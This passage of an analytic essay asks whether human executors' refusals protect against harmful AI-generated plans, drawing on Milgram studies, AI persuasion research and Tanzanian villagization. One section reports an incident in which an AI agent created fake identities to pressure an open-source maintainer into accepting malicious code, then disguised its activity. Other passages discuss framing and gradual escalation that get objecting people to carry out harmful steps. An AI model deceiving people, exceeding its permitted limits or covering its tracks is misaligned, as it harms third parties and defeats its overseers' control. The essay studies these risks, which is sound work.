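How well people check a plan's steps also depends on their experience. He and colleagues report that Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe found the ability to evaluate and correct AI-written code to be concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap between them and novices. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a similar problem when their AI advisers recommended the wrong materials. A planner that chooses inexperienced executors therefore gives up some skill but also avoids some scrutiny.

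### Objecting to the step

People can recognize that a step is harmful and still carry it out. The best-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s. In what volunteers believed was a study of memory, an experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, starting at 15 volts and rising by 15 each time to 450. The shocks were fake, and the man was working with Milgram. *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) reports that in the "baseline" version every volunteer was willing to give 300 volts and 65% continued to 450.

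Milgram's baseline experiment isn't typical of the many versions he ran. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) pooled 21 versions with 740 participants and found that 43.6% went to the maximum shock, so most refused at some point. That share ranged from 0% to nearly 100% across versions, depending on factors such as how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how close the volunteer was to the man receiving the shocks, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey.

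Milgram thought that people could enter an *agentic state*, in which they carry out an authority's orders without feeling fully responsible. Haslam and Reicher argue instead that the volunteers continued when they identified with the experimenter's scientific goals. They note that the volunteers tended to carry on when the experimenter told them "The experiment requires that you continue", but typically refused when he ordered them to and said they had no choice. Fewer people obeyed when Milgram moved the study from Yale to commercial premises. Afterwards, one volunteer wrote that he was happy to have been of service and encouraged Milgram to continue as long as good could come of it.

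If this is right, a planner can weaken objections by giving a harmful plan an attractive purpose. The porters might refuse to ambush a landlord for the firm's convenience but agree if the schedule describes the move as helping a family escape a bully. They would also work harder and more imaginatively, since Haslam and Reicher's committed followers solve problems that merely obedient ones would leave alone. Belief in the cause would therefore both weaken the judgement filter and reduce competence loss.

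The evidence that people obey because they identify with the experimenter is disputed. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, note that volunteers may have rebelled against the direct order because it broke a promise that they could leave at any time. They also cite a recent study in which people obeyed just as much when the researchers presented the experiment as a commercial marketing test. In one of the best-known versions of Milgram's experiment, 62.5% of volunteers obeyed fully, even though experts judged that they would identify more with the man receiving the shocks than with the experimenter.

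Haslam, Reicher and Millard, who support the identification account, report in *Shock Treatment* that estimates of identification correlate strongly with obedience across the versions of Milgram's experiment. They concede that these estimates were made after the fact, because Milgram never measured identification. In the online experiments described in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, 61% of participants completed the task, and participants' willingness to follow instructions depended partly on what they thought of the cause. Identification probably explains part of the obedience, but it's hard to say how much.

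Gradual escalation may also matter. Grzyb and Dolinski describe an older explanation, which is that people tend to continue what they have started. The first shock the volunteer gave was mild, and each later one was only slightly stronger than the one before. A written plan can escalate in the same way. Porters who would refuse to deceive the landlord outright might agree not to mention the date, then to avoid his calls, and finally to tell him the van is for a neighbour.

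None of Milgram's percentages is a safe estimate of how often people would carry out a harmful plan. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology, describes historical research suggesting that Milgram repeatedly adjusted his procedure until it produced high obedience. This makes his baseline figure a poor guide to behavior in ordinary situations, but it makes the experiments more relevant to optimized plans, because an execution-aware planner would also try many ways of presenting a harmful step and keep the one that people accept most often. Suppose twenty versions of a request have acceptance rates spread evenly from 0% to 95%. A version picked at random would succeed 47.5% of the time, but a planner that can predict the rates will choose the one that succeeds 95% of the time.

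### Persuasion and reliance on AI advice

An AI may persuade executors to drop their initial objections. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

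The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something unrelated, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this coaching, they moved opinions by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI.

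In another experiment, either an AI or a professional canvasser asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The average donation was 6.6 pence higher with the canvassers, and 21.3 pence higher with the AI, than after an unrelated conversation.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to come from how much information it can supply. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. A written plan can't answer questions, but it can contain far more claims than anyone could type in a conversation.

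Surprisingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). This is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman's hope that an AI could explain its reasoning to a simpler checker, because the checker would have to tell good explanations from bad ones, and these participants mostly couldn't. However, they were members of the public with a few minutes to decide, while a corporate board could hire experts and take a month.

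The effects also faded. Among people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was undetectable in a new test after about four and a half months. If an AI persuades people at the start to carry out a year-long plan, they may therefore have second thoughts before the end, unless the AI keeps talking to them or schedules the steps that need persuasion early.

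Giving away part of a £1 bonus or changing one's mind about a policy is also very different from harming someone. The participants and persuaders were strangers, and people may trust a colleague's warning more than an AI's arguments. But the study seriously weakens the assumption that people who object at first will keep objecting after an AI tries to persuade them.

People may also accept bad advice even when nobody has tried hard to persuade them. He and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others in which AI help worsened knowledge workers' performance on tasks beyond the model's abilities. They also cite warnings from automation research that people tend to rely too much on a system they supervise when they can't keep up with it. In the medical trials, doctors may also have made the opposite mistake by ignoring some of GPT-4's good suggestions.

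Human judgement is a better safeguard than the fragility of long plans only when people refuse harmful steps more often than harmless ones. Someone who refuses 30% of harmful steps and 2% of harmless ones gives the same protection as someone who refuses 30% of all steps, but preserves most of the benefits. Training people to distrust AI advice in general could make them refuse more often without making them more selective.

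### Being free to refuse

People often continue with a harmful task even when told they can stop. Grzyb and Dolinski ran a shortened version of Milgram's experiment that ended at the tenth switch, and told participants at least three times that they could leave and keep their pay. Of 40 people who only tested the learner, 36 pressed all ten switches, as did 31 of another 40 who had first taught him the material. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but the experimenter had to urge the second group on more often. Having worked with someone may make people more reluctant to harm them, which is a reason to let the porters meet the landlord.

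Having to confront someone openly seems to be a major obstacle to refusing. According to research that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, an average of 11% of people completed the task in versions of Milgram's experiment where they could stop without clashing with the experimenter, compared with 55% where stopping required a clash. The versions differed in other ways too, but this is some of the best evidence for the sceptics, because a porter working alone from a written schedule can leave out a step without confronting anyone.

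Distance can make refusal easier or harder. Dolinski found that people told to shock a "learner" obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room with them and less when the learner was. People following a written plan have no experimenter in the room, which should make refusal easier. But the plan's victims are often elsewhere too, which should make refusal harder. If people had to meet the victim to carry out the plan, only the first effect would remain.

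Much of the advantage of a written plan disappears if an AI supervises the work as it happens. Researchers in Poland had a humanoid robot give the orders in a shortened Milgram experiment. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, by Grzyb and Maj, compared 20 people who took orders from the robot with 20 who took them from a professor and found very high obedience in both groups. Science in Poland reports that 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in obedience between them.

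A later study did find less obedience to a robot supervisor (63%) than to a human one (75%), according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. People also worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot. A machine supervisor may therefore weaken obedience somewhat, but most people still obeyed. These were laboratory studies with physical robots, and an AI that directs paid workers through a phone might get more obedience or less.

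Employers can also penalize refusal. He and colleagues mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI coding tools, and that the online shopping company Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of its staff. Refusing to use a tool is different from refusing to do something harmful, but a worker whose manager tracks how often he follows the software's advice will need to be more certain he is right before he departs from it. If a porter thinks there is a 30% chance that a step is harmful, he may skip it when he won't be penalized, but carry it out when he might lose his job for refusing.

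People who supervise a plan from outside may be freer to refuse harmful steps than those who work on it, because an inspector, for example, doesn't lose his job if the plan fails. But outsiders often see less, so their freedom is useful only if someone gives them the information they need.

### A maintainer who said no

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, accidentally produced a case in which the filter worked. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of those runs included a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

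In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. Someone else who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says some of the 19 actions had limited real-world effects.

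The case deserves weight because the agent tried to defeat human judgement and failed. People didn't carry out the whole plan, since the agent acted on its own and needed a person for only one step. But only a human with the right authority could approve the code, and the fake identities were a robustness step meant to secure that approval. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour to persistent pursuit of the task, which fits the argument that a search can find such steps without having deception as a goal.

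The maintainer was unusually well placed to notice and refuse a harmful change. The maintainer could see the proposed change and had the expertise to judge it. Reviewing strangers' code is a maintainer's normal job, so suspicion was appropriate, and the maintainer could reject the change without defying an employer. An employee who receives a routine instruction from the company's own AI system has fewer of these advantages.

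A single refusal also gives little information about how often people would refuse. It could have come from a maintainer who catches only one such attempt in twenty. Public records often omit successful attacks because nobody notices them, which normally makes people seem better at catching them than they are. This bias matters less here because AISI had the agents' own transcripts and reviewed every run. But its evidence comes from only a few connected incidents, since most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

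The tests also differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to exceed the intended limits to solve the challenge, though agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI isn't sure when the agent realized it was dealing with real people. These conditions make the rate of 10 runs in 122 a poor estimate of how often deployed systems would do this. They are less of a reason to dismiss the maintainer's refusal, because the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

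AISI thinks that several attempts came close to succeeding, that stopping them depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Its staff discovered the problem only after security monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. When people questioned the malicious change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new identity.

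## Abandoned plans and repeated attempts

The Mythos 5 agent had already deceived real people by the time the maintainer refused. A plan that stops partway can still cause harm, and stopping it doesn't prevent another attempt.

### Harm before the last step

Suppose people are certain to adopt a plan and have a 10% chance of completing it. The plan does 100 units of harm if they complete it and 5 if they abandon it. Expected harm is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 units, of which completed plans account for 10. If the chance of completion falls tenfold, to 1%, expected harm falls by only 59%, to 5.95 units, and more than four-fifths of that comes from abandoned plans.

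How much harm an abandoned plan causes depends heavily on when its harmful steps come. A plan with ten steps, each with a 79.4% chance of success once the earlier steps are done, again has a 10% chance of being completed.

| When the 100 units of harm occur | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| At the last step | 10 |
| Evenly over the ten steps | 35 |
| At the second step | 63 |

The early steps of an abandoned plan do lasting harm when nobody can undo them, or when they give something to people who will keep it. A family that calls off its move can unpack the boxes, but it can't easily get back the piano it sold. If the family began by giving a cousin control of its bank account, he may still have that control. Other early steps, such as measuring the doors, leave almost nothing behind. Some harmful plans cause no harm until every part is in place. For example, a burglar who has worked out nine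 of the ten digits of a safe's code hasn't stolen anything yet.

A planner that scores plans only by their chance of success ignores the effects of abandoned plans. It therefore has no reason to leave harmful steps until last, and it may score a plan higher for putting irreversible steps first. A plan for moving house, for example, might end the old lease before loading the van.

### Forced villages in Tanzania

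In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott describes a very large plan that stopped partway. When Tanzania became independent, about 11 million of its 12 million rural people lived scattered across the countryside. Its president, Julius Nyerere, wanted them to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics and clean water, and they would farm communal fields with tractors. He called this policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood". At first he insisted that joining be voluntary, but few people joined, and in December 1973 he made village living compulsory. By Scott's cautious estimate, officials moved at least 5 million people.

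Local officials and villagers had to carry out the plan, and they changed it greatly. In some prosperous regions, officials declared existing settlements to be planned villages. Elsewhere they put up sham villages for a visit by Nyerere and took them down afterwards. Many villagers fled as soon as they could. Others did as little work as they could on the communal fields, and village leaders were reluctant to fine their neighbours for it. Many villages then divided the communal field into plots of perhaps half an acre per household, but people still put most of their effort into their own land.

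Some of the damage came from steps that officials carried out, such as burning many houses so that the owners couldn't return. Other damage came from parts of the plan that failed. Roughly 60% of the new villages were on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent farming, so people had to walk long distances to usable plots. Seed and fertilizer came late, and the promised tractors often didn't come. African Arguments' *Tanzania* cites the political scientist Mahmood Mamdani, who notes that the country exported 540,000 tons of surplus maize in 1970 and imported 300,000 tons in 1974.

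The move wasn't the only cause of the food shortage. A drought in late 1974 halved the harvest after two poor years, and the state paid farmers so little that they had hardly any reason to grow food for sale. Scott says it is difficult to tell how much of the shortage the villages caused.

Even so, the early step of moving people mostly happened, while the later steps that were supposed to make the new places better than the old ones mostly didn't. Scott points out that much of the effect of such schemes comes from what they replace, and a farmer who had lost his house and his familiar soil didn't get them back when the tractor failed to arrive.

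Scott concludes that some departures from the plan (flight, smuggling and foot-dragging) made villagization far less destructive in practice than in theory. People neglected the communal fields and so kept up the private plots that fed them. Carry-through is a single number, so it doesn't show whether villagers dropped a bad step or officials failed to deliver a good one.

The case is weaker evidence about how a highly optimized plan would fail. In Scott's account, the planners wanted villages to look modern, with straight rows of houses along a road, and assumed that what looked right would work, so their scheme was closer to an approval-selected plan. A planner that could predict harvests would probably have rejected many of the sites.

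### Criticism of Scott's account

The historian Lal (2012), in *Self-Reliance and the State*, objects that Scott makes ujamaa look more rigid and sinister than it was. She argues that because he treats it as an example of what modern states generally do, his explanation leaves out its particular ideology and history, and makes an African policy look like a poor copy of a Western one. In her view, he also treats the state as a single actor, which hides its internal divisions and the varied ways people experienced the policy.

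Her example is self-reliance, the policy's central idea. The government told communities not to wait for its help before building roads and schools, but it set up a fund for the cement, nails and iron sheets that villages couldn't supply. Villagers could claim to be following the policy whether they waited for cement or managed without it. This makes it harder to treat ujamaa as one plan and measure how far people departed from it.

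*Sovereignty, Socialism and Development in Postcolonial Tanzania* (Burton, 2016) reviews a later book in which Lal argues that asking why ujamaa failed is the wrong place to start. Lal studied three villages in one region and found experiences ranging from "minimally disruptive to extremely dramatic". Some local party officials benefited, as did young people eager to escape their elders' authority.

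Statistical evidence also indicates that the policy achieved some of its aims. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022), in *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, report that over 80% of rural Tanzanians were living in registered villages within a few years, though a registered village could be an old settlement with a new label. They compared people of primary-school age during the policy with people slightly too old or too young, in districts with more and less villagization. About two decades after the policy ended, those who had gone to school in heavily villagized districts identified more strongly as Tanzanian, and the men among them were more likely to have married outside their ethnic group. They also approved more of one-party rule and demanded less democratic accountability.

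Carlitz and colleagues think these effects came mainly from the new school curriculum, which worked better where the move had disrupted old hierarchies. So an unfinished plan can leave lasting benefits as well as damage, and "harm if left unfinished" should subtract those benefits from the damage. The loss of interest in accountability is a less welcome effect, because people who expect less of their government may be less inclined to refuse its next plan.

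Lal is right that "failure" is a poor description of the whole policy. But her criticism is mostly about why the state acted and what ujamaa meant to people. It doesn't undermine the narrower point that officials moved millions of people and then failed to deliver much of what was supposed to make the move worthwhile.

### Two hundred attempts

Compulsory villages were one of a series of attempts to reorganize farming in Tanzania. Just after the Second World War, Britain began a scheme to clear 3 million acres for peanuts. Its managers gave up in 1950, having cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer peanuts than they had sown. The government tried scores of settlement schemes in the 1960s, and most closed. In 1970, Nyerere ordered the whole population of the Dodoma region into villages, and officials told people that only those who moved would get famine relief. Officials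 used the same threat in the national campaign three years later.

People's failure to complete plans protects much less against many plans than against one. Suppose people complete one plan in fifty, and they try 200 plans, with each outcome independent of the others. The chance that they complete at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, and on average they complete four.

The four completed plans won't be typical of the 200. Suppose 180 of the plans have a 1% chance of completion, and the other 20 have an 11% chance because something in them keeps the people carrying them out going. The average is still 2%, but the 20 sturdier plans account for 55% of completions. If people then try 200 more plans, copied from the completed ones in proportion, the average chance of completion rises to 6.5%, and the sturdier kind accounts for 93% of the new completions.

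If people keep the plans that get finished, repeated trials can favour robustness steps, including coercive ones. This can happen even when every planner is execution-blind and none of them aims for it.

### Why the attempts may not add up

The 98% figure holds only if the plans are independent, and plans from the same planner often won't be. They may all rely on the same mistaken map or need approval from the same inspector. If the 200 plans fall into ten groups of twenty, and all the plans in a group succeed or fail together, the chance of completing at least one falls to 18%. The average number completed is still four, because each group that succeeds yields twenty completed plans. Shared obstacles therefore make a disaster that requires only one completed plan much less likely, but they don't reduce the average total of smaller harms.

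People who want to stop harmful plans can also learn from earlier attempts. Suppose the first attempt has a 2% chance of completion, and each failure teaches the defenders enough to cut the next attempt's chance by a twentieth. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success is only 33%, and further attempts add almost nothing. But defenders can learn only from failures they notice, and if they notice only every fifth one, the chance after 200 attempts is 83%.

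Tanzanian farmers learned from earlier schemes. According to Scott, some tried to get written contracts from officials and asked for the promised services before they moved. The state adapted too. Its planners hoped a very fast move would shock people out of their old habits, and officials destroyed houses so nobody could go back.

*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) provides evidence on who learns from failure. It traces repeated attempts by American medical researchers to win grants, by entrepreneurs to sell or float a company, and by terrorist organisations to carry out attacks that killed someone. Of the three, the terrorist attacks are closest to a harmful plan that other people are trying to stop. The terrorism data cover 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations.

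If success were pure luck, the last failure before a success should be no better than the first. In all three fields it was better on average, though the evidence for entrepreneurs was weaker. Those who eventually succeeded also tried again more quickly after each failure, while those who never succeeded showed no clear improvement in speed or quality. The two groups performed about equally well on their first attempts and failed about equally often, so persistence alone didn't distinguish them.

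Yin and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each attempt has many parts, such as the budget and the biography in a grant application. For each part, people either reuse the best version from their last k attempts or write a new one, whose quality is random. They write a new one with probability (1 − x)ᵅ, where x is the quality of that best version on a scale from 0 to 1. People improve steadily only if k is greater than 1/α.

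With α = 0.4, for instance, the threshold is 2.5. Someone who draws on only the last two attempts will keep losing good versions and stop improving, because even a part that scores 0.9 has a 40% chance of being replaced each time. Someone who draws on the last four will improve at the same long-run rate as someone who remembers everything. Planning software that keeps full records would easily pass this threshold, but it would also have to find out which parts of a failed plan were good.

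These results should worry anyone who relies on defenders to learn, since some terrorist organisations improved despite decades of efforts to stop them. But the study didn't measure what defenders learned. It also grouped organisations by whether they eventually succeeded, and those that happened to improve for other reasons were more likely to end up in the successful group. The number of organisations that never succeeded was of the same order of magnitude as the number that did.

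Streaks of failure were also longer than would be expected from luck alone. Yin and colleagues fitted them with a Weibull curve, the same kind that Ord accepted for AI agents. Suppose half of all actors succeed within 34 attempts, as they would with a constant 2% chance each time. If the chance stays constant, 2% will still be failing after 200 attempts. With a Weibull curve whose exponent is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, 14% will be. Many attempts by one stubborn group are therefore less likely to produce a success than the simple calculation suggests.

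Another reply is that most plans have modest aims. If only one plan in a thousand is harmful, and people complete one in fifty of those, a batch of 200 plans has about a 0.4% chance of leading to a completed harmful one. This is very reassuring for a single removal firm using 200 plans, but less so for a planner with very many customers, because people would complete an average of twenty harmful plans in every million.

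### When repetition favours harmful plans

People can drop harmful plans as well as useless ones, and this is the best reason to expect repetition to improve practice. Suppose harmful and harmless plans are equally common and equally likely to be completed. If people recognise half of the completed harmful plans each round and refuse to copy them, harmful plans will make up only 3% of all plans after five rounds.

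The result changes if harmful plans are more likely to be completed. Suppose they are *a* times as likely to be completed as harmless ones, and people recognise and drop a share *d* of the completed harmful plans. Harmful plans then spread relative to harmless ones whenever *a* × (1 − *d*) is greater than 1. If harmful plans are twice as likely to be completed, people have to drop more than half of them to make them rarer. If they are eight times as likely, which is roughly the advantage coercion had over consultation when few people would have agreed to the plan, people have to drop more than seven in eight.

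So repetition raises the danger only under fairly specific conditions. The attempts must differ enough that some are completed, and someone must copy those. Harmful plans must also be more likely to be completed than harmless ones, by enough to outweigh people's ability to recognise them. That is most likely when the people who choose what to copy don't suffer the harm or hear about it. For example, a removal firm that records only arrival times will keep the schedule that catches landlords by surprise, while one that also records complaints could drop it.

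Tanzania's officials reported how many people they had moved and how many villages they had created, but seldom connected those numbers to incomes or death rates. Regions competed to finish first, and one official said the competition made him give up a more selective approach. By these measures the campaign was a great success, and officials from Ethiopia came to observe it.

Ethiopia's military government began its own full-scale campaign in 1985 and claimed to have settled 4.6 million people within about a year. Surveyors followed a template they had little freedom to adapt, and Scott judges the results even more destructive than in Tanzania. Tanzania's example was at most one cause among several, since Ethiopia's rulers had long resettled people and the country was also suffering from drought. But the government did repeat the part of Tanzania's plan that had worked, moving people into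 villages whether or not they wanted to go.
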